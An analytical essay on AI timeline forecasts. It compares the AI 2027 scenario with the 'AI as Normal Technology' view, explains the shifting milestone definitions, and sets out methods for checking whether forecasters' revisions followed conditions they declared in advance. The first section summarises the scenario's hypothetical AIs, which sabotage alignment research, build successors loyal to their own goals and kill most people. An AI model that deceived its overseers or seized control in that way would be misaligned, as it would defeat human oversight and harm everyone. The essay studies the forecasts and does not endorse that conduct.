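# What AI forecasters said would change their minds, and why their timelines moved in 2025 and 2026

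## The two camps and the milestones they forecast

In April 2025 two groups of writers published incompatible accounts of where artificial intelligence is heading. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a dated scenario in which an AI company automates its own research, reaches superintelligence within a year and may lose control of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades and with people in charge. Both camps have since said what evidence would count against their views, and the *AI 2027* group has moved its dates more than once. To judge those moves, a reader has to know which milestone each date refers to, because the forecasters have used half a dozen and redefined one of them.

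### Two causal stories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, but disclaimed credit for the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The story centers on automated coding, as Lifland retold it in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By early 2026, AI agents let a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, improve its software 1.5 times as fast as humans alone could. In early 2027 they come close to doing all of its coding, and China steals the model. More capable AIs then speed up research, which produces still more capable AIs, and in about a year the company goes from automated coding to superintelligence. Meanwhile, staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people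 intend. A committee of officials and company people votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, the AIs build successors loyal to the AIs' own goals, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work, though Lifland concedes that the company has too little time to be sure it will.

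Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use them), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process, in which organisations, norms and laws also change). They argue that every stage has speed limits. Their main example is electrification, where dynamos did not show up in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned their factories around the production line. The limits are tighter where errors can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

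They think better algorithms do not remove these limits, because regulation, unwritten knowledge and the cost of experimenting on people all lie outside the AI system. In September 2025 they restated in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. The essay describes what they regard as the median outcome, but they attach no probabilities to it and decline to write dated scenarios. When the AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. Their camp therefore has no median date to track, so readers have to look for a change of mind in its arguments.

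### What the milestones mean

Almost all the dated milestones come from the AI 2027 authors and their collaborators. Two of the scenario's technical supplements deal with timing. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would master the coding side of AI research, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how fast AI would advance from there. In December 2025 the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced both with a single model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The exception among these milestones is strong AGI, a term both camps used in a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025).

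| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | On 5% of a company's computing power, run 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers, each doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as its best engineer | Lifland and Jurkovic; Kokotajlo and Lifland |
| Automated Coder (AC) | On 5% of the computing power, replace the whole coding staff: the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI Futures Project |
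| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), April 2025 | Do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, in 30 times as many copies | Kokotajlo and Lifland |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), December 2025 | On 1% of the computing power, choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers; also qualify as an AC | AI Futures Project |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a test: with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States | AI Futures Project |
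| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin that separates the best human from the median professional | AI Futures Project; Kokotajlo and Lifland, in similar words |
| Strong AGI | Learn, adapt, generalise, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and cheaper | Asterisk |

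The SAR kept its name in December 2025 but lost its thirtyfold requirements, so an April date and a December date for it refer to different events. The coding milestone changed in both name and definition, from SC to AC, which requires less. If a forecaster gave 2030 for SC in April and 2030 for AC in December, the date would be the same, but the forecaster must now expect SC later than before.

Strong AGI is close to TED-AI, which is what Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI 2027 mean when they date "AGI". Their medians for strong AGI in the joint essay are the same ones they recorded for AGI that November. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the definition for the essay, but not that a laboratory could build strong AGI by scaling up language models. They regard any form of AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, which would need a long feedback loop with the real world. They call the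 usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

Dates for different milestones can move in opposite directions. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put his own median for AC about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI a year and a half earlier. He moved AC later to allow for unknown errors in the model and for data shortages. He moved TED-AI earlier because he thought the model made the later stages too slow by leaving out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. The choice of definition also affects the date. According to a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who expects powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median by defining it differently.

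The forecast dates are also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply-chain disruption and no slowdown, whether government-imposed or voluntary. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise gave forecasts for a world that goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies pause for safety reasons, a late milestone would not by itself show that a forecast was wrong.

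### The quantities behind the dates

The forecasters predict when an Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating from things they can measure. The main one has been the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculates it from how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and how often an AI completes the same tasks. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic started their forecast from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. This means that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes.

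It is hard to decide what time horizon would amount to a superhuman coder, and Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about it despite using the same data and trend line. Lifland's median was 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours per year, those medians are a little over six doublings apart, which is more than two years of calendar time at the two forecasters' central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling.

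Coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, might be a better trend to extrapolate. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that it would be much better if the data existed, because it is easier to say how much uplift would signal automated coding. The 2026 update therefore added a version of the model anchored to uplift.

Faster coding does not speed up research by the same factor, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but overall algorithmic progress only about 5 times as fast, because researchers would still wait for experiments to run, argue about the results and decide what to try next. That factor of 5 compares progress with AI's help to progress without it at the same moment. The pace of progress, by contrast, is the current speed of AI progress divided by its historical speed, and it can rise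 for reasons other than AI's help.

All of this contributes to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better successors that speed up further development. AI 2027 forecasts that RSI will produce an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of capability gains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, and do not consider it the crux of the dispute.

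### Median and mode

The year in the title of AI 2027 was a mode, the single most likely year. A median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. For most AI milestones the median is later than the mode, because the event cannot happen before today but could take many decades, which gives the distribution a long right tail. The following example uses invented numbers for a forecast made at the end of 2025.

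| Period | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in the period | 10% | 16% | 13% | 9% | 7% | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of arrival by its end | 10% | 26% | 39% | 48% | 55% | 75% | – |

The mode is 2027, while the median of the same forecast is about three years later, in the spring of 2030, when the running total crosses 50%. If 2026 passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, removing the first column and rescaling the rest leaves the mode at 2027 but moves the median to the end of 2030. The median is then more than eight months later only because time has passed.

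In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and other papers had compared its old modal year with a new, later figure from its model and reported the difference as a change of mind. The project's forecasters had moved their timelines later, but by less than that comparison implied, and they admitted that they had not displayed their old medians prominently. By then, Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 was the modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat longer. In the April supplement, the overall medians for a superhuman coder already ranged from 2028 to 2033, depending on the forecaster. Lifland said on the podcast that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published, and shifting the whole plot by a year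 or two would have taken a great deal of work.

The AI Futures Project sometimes reports the arrival date its model gives when every parameter is set to its median. This date can differ significantly from the median arrival date across the many simulations it runs with varying parameters.

### Arrival, speed and takeover

AI 2027 contains separate claims about when a milestone arrives, how fast AI progresses afterwards, and whether AIs then take over. Its authors can revise any one of these without changing the others, though people tend to accept or reject all of them together.

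*Takeoff Forecast* treats the arrival of a superhuman coder separately from the speed of progress afterward. It assumes the coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long later milestones would take. Given that date and no growth in training compute, its median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. A forecaster who expected the coder in 2032 could still expect superintelligence about a year later. Kokotajlo has suggested that this gap might even shrink on a longer timeline, because more computing power would have accumulated by the time AI took over the research.

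The speed claim is also much less certain than the story makes it look. In the December 2025 model, it depends on whether the AIs get better at choosing which research ideas to pursue faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median parameters they don't, and if better judgement were the only improvement, each doubling of the AI-driven research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. Growth in computing power and better coding add to progress in either case.

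The two endings of AI 2027 differ on takeover but share their arrival dates and most of their speed. The outcome depends on a committee vote and on whether a hurried attempt at alignment happens to succeed. A later date for automated coding is therefore weak evidence about the odds of catastrophe, except that it leaves more time to prepare.

The normal-technology position also consists of two separable arguments. AI as Normal Technology bases its economic argument on barriers to diffusion that better capabilities will not overcome, and its safety argument on the claim that people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. But they think attempts to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027 risk inconsistency, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than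 slightly.

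## How to tell whether a revision followed a declared condition

Once a forecast has moved, it is easy to find evidence that fits the move. A reader can guard against this by looking for an update condition, which is an observation the author named in advance as a reason to change a forecast or view. If the observation then occurs and the forecast moves as the author said it would, the revision followed the condition. A revision can be a published change in a probability or a thesis as well as a date, so the same check works for Narayanan and Kapoor.

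### What counts as a condition

The author has to publish the condition before the evidence arrives, and outsiders have to be able to check whether it was met. "AI starts to transform software work" is too vague, since two honest readers could disagree about whether it has happened. "By the end of next year, METR reports an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours" is much better. Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock call this standard "the clairvoyance test" in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011). A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what it meant. The condition also needs a deadline, because without one the author can always reply that the observation is still coming.

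A condition also needs a direction, and preferably a size, such as "I would move my median a year earlier". *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. So a forecaster can move in the promised direction but far too little, and readers can't easily show this unless the forecaster gave a size beforehand.

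*Long range subjective probability* (2016), a study of geopolitical judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, proposed that clashing schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets" on the issues that divide them. An update condition is a one-sided version of such a bet, in which a forecaster stakes their reputation without needing an opponent to agree on the terms.

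### Five verdicts

A revision, or the lack of one, can receive any of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Condition met and followed | The named observation occurred, the forecast then moved the stated way, and no other change explains the move |
| Evidence followed without a prior condition | The author moved because of a new observation, but had not named it in advance |
| Model or definition changed | The author rebuilt the model, corrected a mistake in it or redefined the milestone |
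| Other people's views followed | The author moved toward what other forecasters believed |
| Condition met but no revision | The named observation occurred and the author left the forecast where it was |

Only the last looks like a fault, and even then the author may have a good reason, for example that other evidence arrived at the same time and pointed the other way. Nobody can list every informative observation in advance, so forecasters will often be right to follow evidence they never named. But readers learn less from such a revision, because an author who explains it afterwards can choose among dozens of recent results and will naturally choose the ones that support it.

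Changing the model can greatly improve a forecast, but readers learn from the change about the forecaster's earlier reasoning and little about recent events. The AI Futures Project changed its model in December 2025. Even rephrasing a question can change the answer. Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1. When he split the same question into detailed scenarios, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, though the experts had learned nothing new about Canada.

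Following other people's views can also be sensible, because the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones. But if one forecaster moves to 2030 because a second one did, their agreement is hardly better evidence for 2030 than the second forecast alone.

One published revision may deserve several of these verdicts. The cleanest way to separate them is to put the new data into the old model before switching to the new one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a forecaster's median moves from 2030 to 2032, and that the old model with the new data would have given 2029. The new data made the median one year earlier, and the new model made it three years later. The data were slightly better than the forecaster expected, but a journalist who saw only the two published dates might conclude that AI progress had been disappointing. If the forecaster doesn't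 publish this breakdown, readers have to rely on the forecaster's account of the causes, which is weaker evidence.

### What a condition commits its author to

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. Take a forecaster who gives 40% to a fast view of AI progress and 60% to a slow one. They name an observation that has probability 0.6 if the fast view is right and 0.3 if the slow view is right. In 100 such situations, the fast view would be right in 40, and the observation would turn up in 24 of those. The slow view would be right in 60, and the observation would turn up in 18 of those. So the observation turns up 42 times, and the fast view is right in 24 of them:

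P(fast | seen) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%

In the other 58 situations the observation fails to turn up, and the fast view is right in 16 of them:

P(fast | not seen) = (0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.16 / 0.58 ≈ 28%

A forecaster who names the observation and its two probabilities has committed to one forecast if the observation appears and another if it doesn't. They cannot go up to 57% if it appears and stay at 40% if it doesn't, because they would then expect to end up at about 47% on average, and someone who expects that should already be at 47%.

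The two moves need not be equally large, though. Suppose a dramatic event has a 10% chance of occurring on the fast view and a 1% chance on the slow one. Seeing it would raise the forecaster's probability for the fast view from 40% to 87%, while not seeing it would lower that probability only to 38%. A forecaster who named such an event and barely moved when it failed to occur has done nothing wrong. If an event is equally likely on both views, the forecast should not change whether or not it occurs, however dramatic it is.

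Critics may reject the forecaster's 0.6 and 0.3, but that is a separate dispute about whether the forecaster reads the evidence correctly. Checking whether a revision followed a declared condition only involves comparing what the forecaster later did with what they said earlier.

### Testing a series of probabilities

A reader can sometimes test for irrational updating without knowing what the evidence was. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) worked out how much a rational person should change their mind about a fixed yes-or-no event, such as "an Automated Coder exists by the end of 2027". If the person's current probability is p, their uncertainty is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. Their movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who starts from a correct probability and updates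 by Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof is short. If p changes to q in one step, then the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster's next probability must equal the current one on average, for the same reason that the forecaster in the Bayes example could not expect to end up at 47%. So p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression. In the Bayes example, both quantities are about 0.021.

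Here is the calculation for a forecaster who publishes 0.5, then 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Change in p | Movement | Fall in p(1−p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

This forecaster has moved almost twice as much as we would expect from their gain in certainty. All the excess comes from the second change, when they went from a fairly confident "no" back to above 50%.

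That proves very little about the forecaster, because the equality holds on average over all the ways events could have gone, and perfectly rational people often land above or below it on a single path. Augenblick and Rabin use the example of someone who watches two fair coin tosses and correctly updates the chance of two heads. If heads comes first and tails second, the probability goes from 25% to 50% to zero, and the movement is 5/16. If tails comes first, the movement is only 1/16.

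Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a question that starts at 50% and resolves, a single path with movement above 2.69 is enough to reject rational updating at the 95% level. They suspect the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. The path in the table has a movement of 0.17. To pool many paths in an ordinary statistical test, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 18 paths like this one.

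Too little movement on one path proves even less. They describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, with a small chance of a gaffe each day. If he never makes one, an observer's confidence in his victory rises slightly each day, and the total movement is tiny. AI forecasts with a deadline work similarly, but in the opposite direction. Each month without an Automated Coder should lower the chance of one by the end of 2027, so a long run of small downward revisions can be rational.

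The test does find biases when there is enough data. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied a related test to AI agents, comparing each change in a probability with the probability before it. If an agent is rational, the two are unrelated. A positive slope suggests entrenchment, and a negative slope suggests overreaction.

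Neither test works on the dates that AI forecasters usually publish, because dates lack the fixed ends, 0 and 1, that give probabilities a natural scale for judging whether a change is large. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, can be highly likely for a rational person if nobody knows how spread out the possible outcomes are. Their proof concerns averages, but medians have the same problem and a second one, which is that a rational forecaster can predict which way their median will probably move. The coming year will usually pass without the milestone, and the median then moves later, as in the earlier invented forecast.

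The test doesn't work if the definition of the event changes. A probability for a superhuman coder and a later one for an Automated Coder concern different events, so the difference between them isn't a change in belief. Forecasters could avoid both problems by repeatedly publishing a probability for one event with one deadline. Even then, the test would not replace checking revisions against declared conditions. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a piece of evidence can still pass, because their probabilities look just like those of a rational person who never saw it.

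### How experts defend failed forecasts

Tetlock studied what experts do when events go against them. He had them forecast political and economic events in a project that ran for almost 20 years. About 280 experts volunteered, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The typical participant had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. The blogger Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance.

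Style of thinking did predict accuracy. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and people who combine many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas foxes. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes, and hedgehogs by 19%. In the Bayes example above, the forecaster should lower the probability by 12 points if the observation fails to appear. A typical fox would lower it by about 7 points and a typical hedgehog by about 2. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved their probabilities in the wrong direction.

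Part of the reason may be that the experts worked out their odds by assuming that their own view of the world was correct. Few spontaneously considered how likely the event would be if they were wrong, which is the 0.3 in the example. Without that number, no one can tell how much the evidence should count. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to the things that happened than they really had. People who misremember in this way see no failure to explain, so it is better to rely on dated publications than on a forecaster's recollections.

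Experts who admitted that a forecast had failed often said that they had been almost right. Yet, as Collins notes, almost none of them excused other people who had predicted an event that narrowly failed to happen. Some hedgehogs said that the questions covered too short a period, and that irreversible trends would prove them right in the long run. But they believed in incompatible trends, so most of them had to be wrong in the long run too. Other experts said they had made the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defences, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

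It isn't clear how far this applies to AI forecasters. Tetlock's experts were answering a survey with no serious stakes, and probably answered many questions without much thought. The AI 2027 team published long models under their own names, which gives them more reason to think carefully about their answers but also more reputation to protect afterwards.

These defences are sometimes correct. "Almost right" is a fair reply if the near miss was more likely on the forecaster's view than on the rival view, and if the forecaster would accept the same argument from a rival. Someone who had predicted the break-up of Canada could reasonably point to a close referendum. The close vote would be evidence for their view and should move other people towards it, even though the prediction failed.

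A forecaster who had already allowed for a later date can legitimately say "only the timing was off", but should still lose some confidence in the view that implied the earlier date. The forecaster in the earlier example put 40% on the fast view. If the slow view gave a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by some deadline and the fast view gave it 30%, a missed deadline should lower confidence in the fast view from 40% to 34%. If the fast view gave it 90%, confidence should fall to 7%, because supporters have less room to blame the timing when their view firmly implied the date. If the forecaster in the 30% case sets a new deadline with the same chances and the milestone misses that as well, the 34% should fall to 29%.

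An exemption is easier to accept if the author wrote it down beforehand. If AI companies pause, Lifland and Jurkovic can fairly point to their stated assumption of no slowdown, but they could not fairly add a new exemption after a deadline had passed. Preparing for AI to arrive earlier than one expects may be the right mistake, since being caught unprepared could be far worse than preparing too soon. But that is a reason to prepare early, and the forecaster should still lower the probability.

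## What the fast-takeover authors said would change their minds

The AI 2027 authors have said a good deal about what would change their forecast dates, but very little about what would make them think a takeover less likely. The table grades their statements. A condition is explicit if the author named an observation and said which way it would move the forecast. It is implied if it follows from a number in a published model. "Afterwards" means the author gave the reason only when announcing the revision.

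| When | Who | Observation | Effect on the forecast | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland and Jurkovic | METR's time horizons grow faster or slower than assumed | Coding milestone earlier or later | Implied |
| April 2025 | Lifland and Jurkovic | AI masters a set of research engineering tasks later than about 2026 | Coding milestone later | Implied |
| Winter 2025–26 | Kokotajlo | Continual learning solved in 2026 | Back to the dates in AI 2027 | Explicit |
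| Early 2026 | Lifland | AI success rates fall less steeply as tasks get longer | Supports an accelerating trend | Explicit, no deadline |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project | Nobody at the AI companies expects an AC by 2029 | AC by 2029 unlikely | Explicit |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is impressive | AC needs a shorter time horizon | Afterwards |
| April and August 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Events run at some fraction of AI 2027's pace | Stretch the remaining dates to match | Explicit |
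| – | AI 2027 team | Evidence about alignment | Lower probability of takeover | None found |
| – | Yudkowsky and Soares | Any, short of surviving superintelligence | Lower probability of catastrophe | None found |

### Conditions stated in words

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that by making concrete predictions "we make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". That statement didn't specify what would change their minds. They gave explicit conditions later, mostly in answer to other people's questions.

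The clearest condition is about continual learning, the ability of an AI to keep learning from its work after its developer has finished training it. AI 2027 shows an AI doing this in January 2027, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model post asked in the comments whether that prediction still stood. Kokotajlo replied that he expected continual learning to be mostly solved by perhaps January 2029 or 2030. He added that some Anthropic employees had claimed it would happen in 2026, and that if they were right, things were "exactly on track for the AI 2027 scenario". Otherwise, he expected events to run about two years behind the scenario.

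The condition's weakness is the vague word "satisfactorily", which Kokotajlo used for how well the employees expected the problem to be solved. A company could announce a model with a better memory and call the problem solved, and critics could reasonably disagree. Meeting the condition should also change his forecast more than missing it would, because he thought the employees were probably wrong. If 2026 ends without continual learning, his forecast should hardly change.

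Another reader asked whether much better 80% time horizons from the new models Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 would change the prediction. The team replied that it could easily add new data points to the forecasting model and update the predictions accordingly. This made METR's measurements an explicit reason to change the forecast, with the forecasting model determining the size of each change.

In a third exchange, one of the authors was asked whether another year of data would make the forecast less uncertain, and said that it should on average, but that uncertainty could also go up. If an AC starts to look further away, the forecast spreads over more years, because computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly later on. That is sensible, but it also means that evidence against the fast view makes the forecast vaguer and so harder to test.

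Lifland expects METR's success curves to become less steep if he is right that time horizons will eventually grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less extra input than the one before. METR plots how often an AI succeeds against how long the task takes a person, and fits an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. Lifland thinks AIs will eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length. No task would then be long enough to bring the success rate below 50%, so the time horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so he infers that growth must become superexponential at some stage. "If my theory is true, eventually we'll see the logistic slope flattening", he told AXRP. AXRP released the interview in August 2026, but he gives medians from before the April update, so he said this before either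 of that year's revisions.

He added that the flattening was perhaps not happening yet. He gave no date by which it should happen, so a steep curve is at most weak evidence against his view. He also said that his belief in eventual superexponential growth is "not really sensitive to the past data", although he gives some weight to fitting the data when he sets the numbers. He put 45% on superexponential growth in April 2025 and 90% in the later model.

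This matters because the shape of the trend makes an enormous difference to the date.

### A published model as a set of conditions

Once forecasters publish a model, a reader can put in a new measurement and see how far the forecast date should move. Lifland and Jurkovic never wrote "we would change our minds if", but the table of parameters in their April 2025 supplement gives much of the same information.

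Take the simpler of their two methods, with Lifland's median values. AI starts at an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and needs one of 10 working years, or 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times as long, or 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, it takes 73 months. In the superexponential case, the supplement makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last, so the total for n doublings is

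4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

For 16.3 doublings this comes to 37 months. It can never exceed 45 months, however long a horizon the coder needs. The next table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out AI's help with research and several smaller adjustments, so its dates are illustrations, not the authors' forecasts.

| Assumption | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
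|---|---|---|
| Lifland's medians | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| First doubling takes 5.5 months instead of 4.5 | 16 months later | 8 months later |
| Coder needs a horizon of 1,000 years instead of 10 | 30 months later | 4 months later |
| AI starts one doubling further on | 4.5 months earlier | 4.5 months earlier |

If forecasters learn that the job is a hundred times harder than they thought, those who accept the right-hand column need to move the date by only four months, while those who accept the left-hand column have to move it by two and a half years. This parameter therefore determines how much all the other evidence changes the forecast, yet Lifland says past data has less influence on it than on any other parameter.

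A commenter on the December post, who identified himself as a physicist, rejected the argument for the right-hand column. He reasoned that a person does perhaps 10 years of uninterrupted software work in a career, so an AI that can reliably do 10-year tasks is already superhuman, and its horizon can stay finite forever. Kokotajlo still preferred a superexponential trend, but he called it reasonable to combine an exponential trend with a lower requirement, and pointed out that users of the model can switch the acceleration off. Because the model is published, both men can work out how a new METR result should change their own dates, even though they disagree about the trend.

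The model doesn't, however, include a rule for revising the doubling time itself. Suppose that after a year AI has gained one more doubling than the constant-doubling version predicts. A forecaster could treat this as a lucky head start and move the date 4.5 months earlier. Or they could conclude that the doubling time is really 3.3 months, apply that to the whole remaining distance and move the date 20 months earlier. Either could be right, and the published parameters don't determine which the forecaster will choose.

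Forecasters can also change a parameter by judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the cut to how impressive Opus 4.6 was. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone would make a steadily growing trend reach the requirement about six months sooner. He may well have been right, but no earlier statement had specified what sort of performance would lower the requirement, or by how much. The model itself can change too, and the conditions it implies then change with it. In May 2025 Lifland corrected how the time-horizon method handled diminishing returns to research, and the median moved 13 months later without any news about AI.

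The supplement's other method includes a clearer test. It uses RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR has also given to human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 on five of the tasks, roughly what they thought the best human would score, at no more than the cost of paying a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. They extrapolated the record scores and got a saturation date in 2026. The model then added the time needed to get from saturation to a superhuman coder, so if saturation came a year late, the forecast for the coder would move back by about a year.

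This condition specifies a score, a cost limit and dates, so it nearly meets the clairvoyance test. Jurkovic's 80% interval for saturation ended on 1 November 2026, while Lifland's ran until January 2031. If saturation didn't happen by November 2026, that would clearly surprise Jurkovic but barely surprise Lifland. After criticism from the blogger titotal, the team also agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, which weakens the test for both forecasters.

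The later steps are harder to check. In one of them, AI carries out large software projects from a vague description, without being given tests to check the code. Jurkovic thought this would take three months of progress at the 2024 pace, Lifland thought six, and outside forecasters at the company FutureSearch thought eighteen months. This step would be a good test of whose forecast was right, but Lifland and Jurkovic conceded in a footnote that no benchmark yet existed that could show this.

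In August 2026 the authors gave most weight to coding uplift, which implies simpler conditions. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the doubling time were six months, the AC would arrive about four months later. The same one-month change delays the AC by 16 months in the left-hand column of the time-horizon table, because many more doublings remain.

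Uplift is hard to measure. Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said METR could no longer really measure it because developers don't want to work without AI. Lifland called this "really sad", since he had hoped to rely on uplift in a later model. It is now fairly clear what would follow if the authors' condition were met, but they depend on staff surveys and private estimates to find out whether it has been.

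### Tracking the scenario

In August 2026, Kokotajlo described how a forecaster can also use the scenario itself to update a forecast. The forecaster writes a detailed, concrete trajectory, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast by the same factor.

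Parts of this rule are older. Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario in August 2021, and the April 2025 promise about evaluating who was right covers writing the trajectory and checking it, but not changing the remaining dates. The team had added that step by April 2026 at the latest, when the AI Futures Project wrote that AC would arrive in 2028 if events continued at about 65% of the scenario's pace. So the rule can count as a condition set in advance for revisions after that, but it shouldn't be dated to the publication of AI 2027.

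If a milestone comes m months into the scenario and real progress runs at a fraction v of the scenario's speed, the milestone should come m/v months after the start. Kokotajlo estimated that a pace of 75% would mean an AC in mid-2027 and a pace of 60% would mean early 2028. Both dates fit a milestone about 20 months after the scenario's start in April 2025, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33.

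This commitment is better than most because it works in both directions and fixes the size of the change. But measuring the pace takes a lot of judgement. The authors choose which predictions to score and how to average them, and in August 2026 their estimate of the pace ranged from roughly 70% to 90% depending on those choices. They could remove most of this freedom by publishing the list of measures and their weights before each check.

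The third step of Kokotajlo's rule allows for events to depart from the scenario, but he set no threshold for deciding that they have. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the team tried to choose the most likely outcome for the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs end up with. A wrong detail should therefore count against the scenario much less than an error on a big question would, for example if the government stays out of AI when the scenario has it deeply involved.

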